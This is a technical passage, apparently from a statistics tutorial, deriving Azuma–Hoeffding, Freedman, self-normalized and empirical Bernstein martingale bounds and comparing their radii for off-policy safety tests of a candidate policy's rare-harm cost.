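The *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality*, the martingale version of Hoeffding's bound, needs only the range of each weighted outcome. *Freedman's inequality* also uses how much the outcomes vary, which makes the bound more than three times as tight in the running example. Each inequality gives a *radius*, the amount a tester adds to the average weighted cost to get an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.

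Let $\mu$ be that expected cost, $X_t = W_tC_t$ the weighted cost of episode $t$, and $D_t = \mu - X_t$ the martingale difference, which is positive when the episode makes the candidate look safer than it is. The upper bound fails only if the total $S_n = D_1 + \dots + D_n$ exceeds $n$ times the radius, so both proofs must show that a large positive total is unlikely.

### Exponential supermartingales and Ville's inequality

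A *supermartingale* is a process whose expected next value, given the history, is at most its present value. Both proofs build one of the form

$$M_t = \exp(\lambda S_t - A_t), \qquad M_0 = 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number chosen by the tester and $A_t$ is a running deduction. Each episode multiplies $M$ by $e^{\lambda D_t}$ and by a factor below 1 that comes from the deduction. If the deduction is large enough, the product of the two averages at most 1 given the history, and $M$ is a supermartingale. The deduction for an episode may depend on the history, so it can be larger under a noisy behavior policy and smaller under a quiet one.

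The expected value of $M_n$ is then at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20. In general, $M_n$ reaches $1/\delta$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. In all other runs, taking logarithms gives

$$S_n < \frac{L + A_n}{\lambda}, \qquad L = \ln(1/\delta),$$

and $L$ is about 3.0 for an error probability of 5%.

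*Ville's inequality* strengthens this by showing that the probability that $M_t$ *ever* reaches $1/\delta$, at any sample size, is also at most $\delta$. $M_t$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets a favorable bet. If the gambler stops on reaching $1/\delta$ dollars, the expected final wealth is at most one dollar. Wealth is never negative, so the probability of reaching $1/\delta$, multiplied by $1/\delta$, is also at most 1. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the result to Jean Ville's 1939 work and adds that people often credit it to Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged Ville's priority.

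A bound with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore holds at every sample size simultaneously without a correction to $\delta$, although it is tight only near one sample size. The alternative is to divide the error probability among the sample sizes. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, 2026) does this for a system that monitors a model's prediction errors for signs of an attack or a fault. It assigns $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ to sample size $t$, which adds up to $\delta$ over all sample sizes. At $t = 2{,}000$, this raises $L$ from 3.0 to 18.7 and makes a bound proportional to $\sqrt{L}$ about 2.5 times as wide. The online article *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* notes that some papers add such a correction to Freedman's inequality, although the inequality already holds at every sample size.

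### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Suppose that, given the history, $D_t$ lies in an interval of width $c_t$. The interval may depend on the history but not on the outcome of episode $t$. *Hoeffding's lemma* gives the necessary deduction:

$$E[e^{\lambda D_t} \mid H_t] \le e^{\lambda^2 c_t^2/8}.$$

For the proof, let $K(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Then $K(0)=0$, and $K'(0)=0$ because $D_t$ has mean zero given the history. The second derivative $K''(\lambda)$ is the variance of $D_t$ when its conditional distribution is reweighted in proportion to $e^{\lambda D_t}$. A variable confined to an interval of width $c_t$ has variance at most $c_t^2/4$, with equality when it takes each endpoint with probability $1/2$. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives $K(\lambda) \le \lambda^2c_t^2/8$.

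With $A_n = \frac{\lambda^2}{8}\sum c_t^2$, the total $S_n$ stays below

$$\frac{L}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_t c_t^2$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If the sum of squared ranges is a fixed number, the best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{8L/\sum c_t^2}$, and the radius is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{L}{2}\sum_t c_t^2}.$$

In *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, Hoeffding (1963) proved the bound for independent random variables and, as Howard and colleagues note, also considered extending it to martingales. In *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*, Azuma (1967) proved a version of the lemma for bounded martingale differences, as a step toward results on how weighted sums behave in the long run.

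Azuma's version, which many textbooks repeat, assumes that each difference lies between $-K$ and $K$. This makes the bound looser than necessary for weighted costs. Under the first policy of the running example, a weighted cost lies between 0 and 3, so $D_t$ lies in an interval of width 3. A tester who uses only the bound $-3 \le D_t \le 3$ assumes a width of 6 and gets a radius twice as large.

### The range sum depends on the interim verdict

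Weighted costs have a range of 3 under the first policy and 1.2 under the second. If the second policy passes its interim test, the squared ranges add up to 1,000 × 9 + 1,000 × 1.44 = 10,440, and the formula gives a radius of 0.0625. If it fails, the sum is 18,000 and the radius is 0.0821.

The tester may not wait for the verdict and then insert the matching sum. The best $\lambda$ is 0.0479 for a sum of 10,440 and 0.0365 for 18,000. If the tester chooses between them after the verdict, the $\lambda$ in the factor for episode 300 depends on how that episode turned out. The factor's expected value given the history may then exceed 1, and $M$ may no longer be a supermartingale. As with a reused test set, one verdict can at most double the error probability, here to 10%, and each further verdict can double it again.

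There are several valid alternatives:

| Method | Radius if the second policy passes | Radius if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the sum afterwards (error probability up to 10%) | 0.0625 | 0.0821 |
| Use the cap of 18,000 in every case | 0.0821 | 0.0821 |
| Allow an error probability of 2.5% for each verdict | 0.0694 | 0.0911 |
| Fix $\lambda$ = 0.0365 beforehand | 0.0649 | 0.0821 |

Fixing $\lambda$ is the best of the valid methods here. The tester can insert the actual range sum into the bound afterwards, because the proof allows the deductions to depend on the history. Only the choice of $\lambda$ must not depend on later events. The chosen value suits the larger sum and makes the bound only slightly looser when the smaller one occurs.

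*OEUVRE* (Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh, 2025) estimates the current loss of a model that keeps learning from incoming data. It applies Azuma–Hoeffding with weights and a cap fixed beforehand, basing the cap on how much one new observation can change the model. Its guarantees therefore exclude learning algorithms whose step sizes adapt to the data, such as the widely used Adam.

The tester can shrink the radius further by changing $\lambda$ between episodes, as long as each value is predictable. For example, $\lambda$ can be 0.0365 in the first half and, if the second policy passes, 0.126 in the second half. Each second-half episode then counts about 3.4 times as much in the average, and the radius falls to 0.045. If the second policy fails, $\lambda$ stays at 0.0365 and the radius is still 0.0821.

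These radii are all too large to be of much use with a cost limit of 0.05. A radius of 0.0649 exceeds the limit by itself, so the test would reject a candidate even if the log contained no harm. With a radius of 0.045, a candidate would pass only if its average weighted cost were below 0.005, which is less than a sixth of its true harm rate.

### Freedman's inequality

Azuma–Hoeffding is so loose here because it uses the largest variance possible for the range, $c_t^2/4$. For an episode under the first policy, that is 2.25, but the true variance is 0.075 because harm is rare. Over the whole log, with the second policy approved, these maximum variances sum to 2,610, about 24 times the true conditional variance sum of 109.

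David Freedman's 1975 paper *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales* treats the sum of conditional variances as a clock for the martingale. The size of the total depends on the time on this clock rather than on the number of episodes. In the running example, a thousand episodes advance the clock by 75 units under the first policy and by 34 under the second.

Write $V_n$ for the conditional variance sum, and suppose that no $D_t$ exceeds $R$. In the form given by Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, the inequality reads

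$$P(S_n \ge x \text{ and } V_n \le v) \le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2/2}{v + Rx/3}\right)$$

for any positive $x$ and $v$. It also holds for the probability that both conditions are true together at any sample size. For independent observations, $V_n$ is a fixed number and the result is Bernstein's inequality.

The proof needs a smaller deduction than Hoeffding's lemma provides. Take $R = 1$, since rescaling gives the general case.

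1. The function $(e^y - 1 - y)/y^2$ increases with $y$. Since $D_t$ is at most 1, this implies
$$e^{\lambda D_t} \le 1 + \lambda D_t + (e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda)D_t^2.$$
2. Take expected values given the history. The middle term disappears, and the expected value of $D_t^2$ is the conditional variance $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Since $1 + z \le e^z$, the expected value of $e^{\lambda D_t}$ is at most $\exp\{(e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda)(V_t - V_{t-1})\}$.
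3. The process $M_t = \exp\{\lambda S_t - (e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda)V_t\}$ is therefore a supermartingale. This step uses the fact that each conditional variance is predictable.
4. If $S_t \ge x$ and $V_t \le v$, then $M_t$ is at least $\exp\{\lambda x - (e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda)v\}$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most $\exp\{-\lambda x + (e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda)v\}$.
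5. For $\lambda$ below 3, $e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda$ is at most $\lambda^2/(2 - 2\lambda/3)$. Substituting this and setting $\lambda = x/(v + x/3)$ gives the stated form.

For a single episode under the first policy, with $\lambda = 0.138$, the logarithm of the expected value of $e^{\lambda D_t}$ is 0.0006. The deduction that offsets it is 0.0007 in Freedman's proof and 0.0214 with Hoeffding's lemma.

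### A one-sided bound for costs

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives the radius:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{RL}{3} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{RL}{3}\right)^2 + 2Lv}\right).$$

The proof needs only an upper limit on $D_t$, not a lower one. This is a considerable advantage for an upper bound on cost, which fails only when the weighted costs are too low. Weighted costs cannot be negative, so $D_t = \mu - X_t$ is at most $\mu$, and $\mu$ is at most 1 because no episode costs more than 1. The tester can therefore use $R = 1$ however large the weights are.

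A lower bound on rewards does not have this advantage, because it fails when the weighted rewards are too high. If the first policy took B only 1% of the time, each use of B would have a weight of 60, and $R$ would have to be about 60. The terms with $R$ would then make the radius at least 0.06 after 2,000 episodes, compared with at least 0.001 when $R = 1$.

If the second policy passes, the true variances in the running example sum to 109. The radius is then 0.0133, so an average weighted cost of 0.032 gives an upper bound of 0.045, which is low enough to approve the candidate. But the tester does not know the true variances, because they depend on the unknown harm rates.

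### A large deviation together with a small variance sum

Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that the total is large and the variance sum is small in the same run. This joint probability can be low even if large totals are common among the runs with a small variance sum. For example, if the variance sum stays below $v$ in only 5% of runs, a 5% bound on the joint probability allows a large total in every one of those runs.

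For this reason, a tester cannot calculate the variance sum at the end and use it as $v$ to get a radius. That is the same mistake as inserting the range sum after the interim verdict. If $v$ is a cap that the variance sum can never exceed, the second condition always holds and the inequality directly bounds the probability of a large total.

The joint form also lets the tester use a cap that might fail. The probability of a large total is at most the joint probability plus the probability that the variance sum exceeds the cap. If the cap fails in at most 1% of runs, a 5% bound on the error probability rises to 6%. *Near-Optimal Space and Time Cut Sparsification in Turnstile Streams* (2026) uses the inequality this way to analyze a method for compressing large networks. The paper notes that there is no need to condition the individual differences on the cap holding. Such conditioning can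 give the earlier differences a nonzero mean, because it selects runs by their later variance.

### Bounding the variance of weighted costs

A simple argument gives a cap without any estimate of the variance. If a weighted cost lies between 0 and the largest possible weight $w$, then $X_t^2 \le wX_t$. Taking expected values given the history,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_t \mid H_t) \le E[X_t^2 \mid H_t] \le w\mu.$$

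The variance is therefore at most the largest weight times the candidate's true cost. For the first policy, this bound is 3 × 0.032 = 0.096, and the true variance is 0.075. For the second, the bound is 0.038, and the true variance is 0.034.

The argument is common in reinforcement learning theory. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) applies it to the gap between an algorithm's optimistic estimate of future reward and the true value of its policy. An earlier analysis used Azuma–Hoeffding for this step, which left an error term that grew with the square root of the number of episodes even in an environment with no randomness. Freedman's inequality with the variance cap removes that term because the variance shrinks as the gap shrinks.

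The cap still depends on the unknown $\mu$, but the tester only has to decide whether $\mu$ exceeds the limit. The tester can therefore assume the candidate's cost is exactly 0.05 and calculate how low the average weighted cost could plausibly fall. At that cost, the variance is at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 per episode under the first policy and 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 under the second. The variance sum is at most 210 if the second policy passes and 300 if it fails.

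Fixing the larger cap beforehand gives a radius of 0.0217, so the test approves the candidate only if the average weighted cost is below 0.05 − 0.0217 = 0.0283. A candidate with a cost above 0.05 could have a larger variance and therefore a larger radius, but the radius grows by only about 0.2 per unit of extra cost at the limit, and by less at higher costs. Such a candidate is therefore even less likely to pass than one at the limit, so controlling the error at the limit is enough.

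If the tester knew in advance that the second policy would pass, the cap of 210 would give a radius of 0.0182. Fixing $\lambda = 0.138$ beforehand, a value suited to the cap of 300, gives a radius of 0.0184 if the second policy passes and 0.0217 if it fails. After a pass, the candidate needs an average weighted cost below 0.0316 to be approved. Its true rate is 0.032, so it would be approved only about half the time. If the first policy ran throughout, its chance of approval would be a little over a quarter.

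Using the one-sided range more carefully helps only slightly. At the limit, $D_t$ is at most 0.05, so the tester may set $R$ to 0.05 instead of 1. This lowers the 0.0182 to 0.0178.

Most of the remaining loss comes from not knowing the harm rates. The variance cap is almost exact for an environment in which A is harmless and B causes harm with probability 0.083. In that environment, the candidate would also have a cost of 0.05, and its variance under the first policy would be 0.1475, just below the cap of 0.15. No inequality that uses only the weights and the cost limit can exclude this environment. A tighter bound has to use the variation in the observed costs, as self-normalized inequalities do.

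### Peeling over variance levels

A single $\lambda$ works well in the running example because the two possible caps, 210 and 300, are close together. After a long series of approvals, the possible caps could be much further apart. Suppose 2,000 test episodes come from many behavior policies, and the average of their largest weights could be between 1 and 64. With a cost limit of 0.05, the cap on the variance sum could then be between 100 and 6,400.

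*Peeling* deals with this by applying Freedman's inequality to several levels of the variance sum at once:

1. Before the data arrive, the tester divides the possible values into levels, each ending at twice the value of the one before. Here the levels end at 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400.
2. Each level gets an equal share of the error probability, here $\delta/6$, and its own radius, which the tester calculates from the upper end of the level.
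3. After the last episode, the tester adds up the largest weights from the log, multiplies the sum by 0.05 and uses the radius of the level that contains the result.

If the final bound is wrong, then in at least one level the total was too large while the variance sum was below that level's upper end. Freedman's inequality limits the probability of this combination at each level, and the six probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. Peeling therefore relies on the inequality's joint form, which also prevented the tester from inserting the variance sum directly.

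Peeling increases the radius in two ways. Dividing the error probability by six raises $L$ from 3.0 to 4.8, which makes the radius about 26% larger. Rounding up to the end of a level can also double the variance used, which increases the radius by up to about another 41%. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) gives a general version of the argument for quantities whose size is random. This version multiplies the error probability by the number of doublings and at most doubles the bound.

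The following table compares the methods. The first column shows the cap on the variance sum that the tester finds at the end:

| Final cap | Radius if known in advance | Always using 6,400 | One $\lambda$, suited to 800 | Peeling with six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| 6,400 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.158 | 0.125 |

Peeling is never the best method in this table, but its radius is at most about 50% larger than the radius for a cap known in advance. A single $\lambda$ is better when the tester can guess the final cap to within a factor of a few, and much worse when the guess is far too low. In the running example, peeling with one level for each verdict would give a radius of 0.0203 if the second policy passes and 0.0241 if it fails, both larger than the 0.0184 and 0.0217 from a single $\lambda$.

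When the variance sum has no upper limit, the tester can use infinitely many levels, giving each a smaller share of the error probability. *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* does this with a grid of values for $\lambda$. The extra term inside the logarithm then grows only with the logarithm of the variance sum, so it widens the radius very slowly, but the constants still matter at realistic sample sizes. For a final cap of 210, the article's formula gives a radius of 0.047, more than two and a half times the 0.0182 the tester could get by knowing the cap in advance. Calculating the bound for each value of $\lambda$ and taking the smallest reduces the radius to 0.029. This is valid for the same reason and takes only a few lines of code.

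### Choosing between the two inequalities

For a safety test on rare harms, Freedman's inequality needs far less data than Azuma–Hoeffding. Suppose the first policy collects all the data, and the tester wants a radius of 0.018, so that an average weighted cost of 0.032 just meets the limit. Azuma–Hoeffding then needs about 42,000 episodes, while Freedman's inequality with the variance cap needs about 2,900.

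The gap between the two radii widens as the largest weight grows, because the Azuma–Hoeffding radius is proportional to that weight and the Freedman radius is roughly proportional to its square root. With a largest weight of 60 and 2,000 episodes, Azuma–Hoeffding would give a radius of 1.64, which is useless for a cost that cannot exceed 1. Freedman's inequality would give 0.095. That is still too large for a limit of 0.05, so even Freedman's inequality cannot show that a candidate is safe from a log in which the behavior policy hardly ever did what the candidate often does.

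As a rough rule, Freedman's inequality with the variance cap is better than Azuma–Hoeffding when the cost limit is below a quarter of the largest weight. At exactly a quarter, the cap equals the variance that Azuma–Hoeffding already allows for. The threshold is 0.75 for the first policy and 0.3 for the second, so a cost limit of 0.05 is far below both.

Azuma–Hoeffding gives a smaller radius than Freedman's inequality when outcomes vary almost as much as their range permits. With 2,000 unweighted costs of 0 or 1, this happens if the true rate is between about 40% and 60%, even if the tester knows the variance and uses it in Freedman's inequality with $R = 1$. The gain is at most about 2% of the radius.

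Azuma–Hoeffding can also be the better choice when outcomes can be negative, as doubly robust outcomes can. The argument for the variance cap requires nonnegative outcomes, so the tester must first add a constant to make them all nonnegative. Suppose the outcomes lie between −1 and 3, with an expected value of 0.05 at the limit. After adding 1, they lie between 0 and 4 with an expected value of 1.05, so the cap is 4.2 per episode. Azuma–Hoeffding allows for a variance of only 4 and needs no assumption about the expected value.

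## Bounds scaled by the observed variation: self-normalized inequalities

The best λ for a martingale bound depends on how much the data will vary, which in an approval loop depends on which policies pass their tests. Let $Q_n$, the *variation* of the log, be the sum over episodes of $c_t^2/4$, the largest variance that each episode's range permits. In the running example, $Q_n$ is 2,610 if the second policy passes and 4,500 if it fails. Always using 4,500 gives a radius of 0.0821. Using the realized 2,610 after a pass reduces the radius to 0.0625, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

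In the stopped random walk that Yuan constructs, the sum of squared steps equals the sum of the conditional variances, so even a bound that uses the exact variances fails.

A *self-normalized inequality* lets the tester use the realized variation, but its radius is somewhat larger. It divides the total error by the square root of the variation in the same data, much as Student's t-statistic divides by the sample's standard deviation. Unlike self-normalized importance sampling, which changes the estimate, a self-normalized inequality changes only the radius.

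### Averaging over λ

By Hoeffding's lemma, $\exp(\lambda S_n - \lambda^2 Q_n/2)$ is a supermartingale for every real λ. After the last episode, it is largest at $\lambda = S_n/Q_n$, where it equals $\exp(S_n^2/2Q_n)$. But de la Peña, Klass and Lai (2004) point out in *Self-normalized processes* that one cannot maximize over λ inside the expected value, so the bound of 1 that holds for each fixed λ does not carry over to this maximum and cannot justify inserting the realized variation. One can instead average over λ with weights fixed beforehand. In the gambling picture, the gambler divides the first dollar among many strategies, one for each λ, and adds up the winnings. None of the bets is favorable, so the combined wealth is also a supermartingale.

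Statisticians call this the *method of mixtures*. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, trace it to work by Robbins and Siegmund in 1970. The usual weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\rho$, where the tester chooses ρ before the data arrive. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$\lambda S_n - \frac{\lambda^2(Q_n+\rho)}{2} = \frac{S_n^2}{2(Q_n+\rho)} - \frac{Q_n+\rho}{2}\left(\lambda - \frac{S_n}{Q_n+\rho}\right)^2,$$

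and integrating over λ leaves

$$M_n = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{Q_n+\rho}}\;\exp\left(\frac{S_n^2}{2(Q_n+\rho)}\right).$$

This process starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches $1/\delta$ with a probability of at most δ. In all other runs,

$$|S_n| < \sqrt{(Q_n+\rho)\left(2L + \ln\frac{Q_n+\rho}{\rho}\right)}$$

at every sample size. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove this last part slightly differently. They consider the first sample size at which the bound fails, which is a stopping time, and show that the bound holds at any stopping time with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The probability that such a first failure ever occurs is therefore at most δ.

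### The price of not knowing the variation

At a 5% error probability, a good choice for ρ is about an eighth of the variation the tester expects. With ρ = 326, an eighth of 2,610, the radius is 0.078 if the second policy passes. That is larger than the invalid 0.0625 and only slightly smaller than the 0.082 from the fixed cap. If the second policy fails, the radius is 0.102, which is worse than the fixed cap. The choice of ρ matters little, since an eighth of 4,500 also gives 0.078 and 0.102.

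Part of the loss comes from guarding against errors in both directions, although a safety test only needs an upper bound on cost. Averaging over only positive values of λ has almost the same effect as doubling δ in the formula, and reduces the two radii to 0.071 and 0.094. The single fixed λ from the previous section still gives smaller radii, 0.065 and 0.082. The tester has little reason to use a mixture when there are only two possible values and they differ by less than a factor of two.

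Mixtures are more useful after a long series of approvals. Suppose 2,000 test episodes come from many behavior policies, and the largest weight could turn out to be 1 throughout, 3 throughout or 10 throughout. The variation is then 500, 4,500 or 50,000:

| Final variation | Radius if known in advance | Always using 50,000 | One λ, suited to 4,500 | Normal mixture, ρ = 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.027 | 0.274 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
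| 4,500 | 0.082 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| 50,000 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.497 | 0.364 |

A single λ is best when the guess is right, but the mixture is better when the guess is much too high or too low. The mixture serves the same purpose as peeling, but uses a continuous range of λ instead of a list of levels.

### Observed squares can mislead when harm is rare

All these radii are too large for a cost limit of 0.05 because their variation is calculated only from the ranges of the outcomes. The tester would like to use squares observed in the log instead. To test whether the candidate's cost could be 0.05, the tester can calculate each $D_t = 0.05 - X_t$ and add up the squares.

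This is valid if each difference is symmetric given the history, meaning that $D_t$ and $-D_t$ are equally likely. For a difference of size $d$, the two signs then contribute an average of $\cosh(\lambda d)\,e^{-\lambda^2d^2/2}$, which is at most 1. De la Peña and colleagues use this to replace $Q_n$ with $\sum D_t^2$ without limiting the size of the differences. Yuan describes an extension by Bercu and Touati (2008) to differences that are "heavy on the left", which roughly means that cutting off extreme values on both sides at the same distance from zero never gives the difference a positive mean. A difference that is usually slightly negative and occasionally very positive meets this condition.

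For a test of rare harms, the differences are skewed in the opposite direction. $D_t$ is slightly positive in nearly every episode and very negative in the few harmful ones. Suppose a log has 100 episodes, all with a weight of 1, and the harm rate is 1%. The log has a 37% chance of containing no harm. Every difference is then 0.01, so the total is 1 and the sum of squares is only 0.01. With ρ = 0.12, again about an eighth of the expected variation, the formula allows a total of at most 0.89. The bound therefore fails in 37% of runs instead of 5%, because the absence of harms makes the candidate look safe and also reduces the observed variation.

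A lower bound on rare rewards does not have this problem, because an unusually high total then comes with large observed squares.

A partial solution is to mix observed squares with conditional variances. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, list the following variation among those that work for any martingale differences with finite variance:

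$$\tfrac13\sum_t D_t^2 + \tfrac23\sum_t E[D_t^2 \mid H_t].$$

The second sum is unknown, but for a candidate exactly at the cost limit, the variance cap from the previous section limits it to 210 if the second policy passes and 300 if it fails. If the observed squares equal their expected values, the first sum is about 110 after a pass and 151 after a failure, so the mixed variation is 177 or 250. With λ = 0.138, the value used earlier for Freedman's inequality, the radius is 0.0170 after a pass and 0.0195 after a failure. Freedman's inequality gives 0.0184 and 0.0217.

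### An empirical Bernstein bound for dependent data

*Empirical Bernstein bounds* avoid the variance cap altogether. They measure each outcome's distance from a prediction and use a larger deduction per squared unit, which protects against the rare large outcomes that have not yet appeared. The Maurer–Pontil bound is of this type but needs independence for its variance step. The martingale versions rest on an inequality from Fan, Grama and Liu (2015). For any $b \ge -1$ and any $\ell$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

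$$e^{\ell b - \psi(\ell)b^2} \le 1 + \ell b, \qquad \psi(\ell) = -\ln(1-\ell) - \ell.$$

For small $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$ is close to the $\ell^2/2$ of the normal mixture, but it grows without limit as $\ell$ approaches 1.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues use this to get a lower bound on rewards. The same argument with the sign reversed gives an upper bound on costs. Suppose no weighted cost exceeds $R$, and let $m_t$ be a nonnegative prediction of $X_t$ made from earlier episodes, such as the average weighted cost so far.

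1. Set $b = (m_t - X_t)/R$, which is at least −1, and $\ell = \lambda R$.
2. Take expected values given the history. The right-hand side becomes $1 + \lambda(m_t - \mu)$, which is at most $e^{\lambda(m_t-\mu)}$.
3. Multiply both sides by $e^{\lambda(\mu - m_t)}$. This gives
$$E\left[\exp\left(\lambda(\mu - X_t) - \frac{\psi(\lambda R)}{R^2}(X_t - m_t)^2\right)\Big|\,H_t\right] \le 1.$$

The product of these factors over the episodes is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives a closed formula for the upper bound:

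$$\mu < \frac1n\sum_t X_t + \frac{1}{\lambda n}\left(L + \frac{\psi(\lambda R)}{R^2}\sum_t (X_t - m_t)^2\right).$$

The tester can compute the bound from the log, $R$ and λ, without knowing the harm rates or a cap on the variance.

In the running example, $R$ is 3. If the sum of squares equals its expected value, it is about 109 after a pass and 150 after a failure. With λ = 0.138 again, the radius is 0.0161 after a pass and 0.0181 after a failure. An estimate of 0.032 after a pass gives an upper bound of 0.048, low enough for approval. Because the estimate varies randomly, the candidate passes a little over 60% of the time, compared with about half the time under Freedman's inequality with the variance cap. If the first policy ran throughout, the candidate passes about half the time, compared with a little over a quarter under Freedman's inequality.

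This bound is also tighter than the Maurer–Pontil bound, although it holds under weaker assumptions. With 2,000 episodes from the first policy, Maurer–Pontil gives a radius of 0.030. The Maurer–Pontil bound is looser partly because it divides δ equally between the mean and the variance. The martingale version includes the squares in the supermartingale, so it doesn't need a separate variance step. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) derive a bound of this form for bounded observations. Yuan notes that if the conditional variance is constant, the radius of this bound approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2L/n}$, the leading term of Bernstein's inequality with a known variance σ². Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also introduce betting bounds, which are usually tighter still but have no closed formula.

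### Why the running mean must be predictable

In step 2, the expected value of $m_t - X_t$ is $m_t - \mu$ only if the history determines $m_t$. The history does not determine the mean of the whole log, which statistical software uses for the sample variance, because that mean depends on $X_t$ and all later outcomes.

If $m_1$ were the average up to and including episode 1, it would equal $X_1$, and the squared distance would be zero. The factor would then be $e^{\lambda(\mu - X_1)}$ with no deduction. Its expected value is above 1 whenever the outcome is random, so the process would no longer be a supermartingale.

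In a long log, the error is hard to notice. In the running example, squares around the final mean add up to only about 0.6 less than squares around the running mean, out of 109. The difference would hardly affect the error probability here, but the proof does not cover using the final mean. To use the predictable version, the tester only has to calculate the average before adding each new outcome and choose a starting value for the first episode.

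A poor prediction widens the bound but never invalidates it, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues can cap the prediction instead of the outcomes. Earlier versions of the lemma required each outcome to be at most 1 below its true mean, while theirs only requires it to be at most 1 below the prediction. The mirrored outcomes $W_t(1-C_t)$ are never negative, so capping the prediction at 1 is enough, and the tester does not need to know the largest weight. By contrast, the treatment-effect bounds in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) require a known limit on the weights.

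For rare harms, the extra noise from mirroring raises the radius to 0.042 after a pass and 0.055 after a failure, even with a λ suited to mirrored outcomes.

### Choosing λ from earlier data

The tester can also let λ change from episode to episode, as long as each value is predictable. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from earlier episodes and setting

$$\lambda_t = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{n\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2}},$$

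with a cap so that $\psi$ stays small. Their variance estimate starts from a prior guess, which matters when harm is rare, because the first hundred episodes may contain no harm at all.

In the running example, the tester could use 0.138 in the first half and, if the second policy passes, 0.27 in the second half, where no weight exceeds 1.2. The range is also predictable, so $R$ can fall from 3 to 1.2 at the same time. These changes reduce the radius after a pass from 0.0161 to 0.0137, and the candidate passes about three-quarters of the time.

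Changing λ gives some episodes more influence, so the result bounds a weighted average of the candidate's expected cost. This average may differ from the plain one, but only if harm rates drift. A fixed λ avoids this problem, and so does a mixture over λ whose weights do not depend on the data. The normal distribution no longer works as the mixture because the proof requires λ to stay below $1/R$. Howard and colleagues therefore use a form of the gamma distribution, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues adapt it to weighted outcomes. In the running example, such a mixture gives a radius of about 0.019 after a pass and 0.022 after a failure.

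| Method | Second policy passes | Second policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding, one λ | 0.0649 | 0.0821 |
| Normal mixture over ranges | 0.078 | 0.102 |
| Freedman with variance cap, one λ | 0.0184 | 0.0217 |
| One-third observed squares, one λ | 0.0170 | 0.0195 |
| Empirical Bernstein, one λ | 0.0161 | 0.0181 |
| Empirical Bernstein, gamma mixture | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Empirical Bernstein, mirrored outcomes | 0.042 | 0.055 |

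Howard and colleagues also derive an empirical Bernstein bound whose total error grows with $\sqrt{V\ln\ln V}$, where $V$ is the observed variation. This is the slowest growth possible for a bound that holds at every sample size. Mixtures grow slightly faster, with $\sqrt{V\ln V}$, but the mixture was much tighter in simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) derives a formula that is centered at the plain average and allows the mean to drift. Chugg and Ramdas found no tighter closed formula for that purpose at sample sizes up to about a million.

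### Tests based on a linear cost model

Importance weights become unmanageable when episodes are long or the candidate often takes actions that the behavior policy rarely took. A team may then prefer to model the cost. In a linear model, a vector $x_t$ of *d* numbers describes each situation and action, and the expected cost is $\theta \cdot x_t$ for an unknown $\theta$. The team estimates $\theta$ by least squares and predicts the candidate's cost from $\bar x$, the average description of the actions it would take.

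Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues extend the mixture argument to this case. The total error becomes a vector, $S_n = \sum \eta_t x_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the difference between the observed cost and its expected value. The variation becomes a matrix, $G_n = \sum x_t x_t^\top$, which records how much data there are in each direction. For costs between 0 and 1, their theorem gives

$$S_n^\top (G_n + \rho I)^{-1} S_n \le \frac14\Big(2L + \ln\det(I + G_n/\rho)\Big)$$

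at every sample size, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The determinant plays the role of $(Q_n+\rho)/\rho$ in the scalar formula. Anyone who implements the paper's general form should take it from Theorem 3, because the corollary for all sample sizes has a misprinted exponent.

In the running example, *d* is 2, with one number marking action A and the other marking action B. Suppose the second policy passes, and the log contains 1,300 uses of A and 700 of B. With ρ = 0.02, and assuming only that both harm rates lie between 0 and 1, the radius for the candidate is 0.071, compared with 0.080 from the tape argument for plain averages. Both bounds cover every mixture of A and B at once, so the developer can choose the candidate after seeing the data. The new radius is still more than four times the empirical Bernstein radius, mainly because the bound uses the range of the costs instead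 of their variance.

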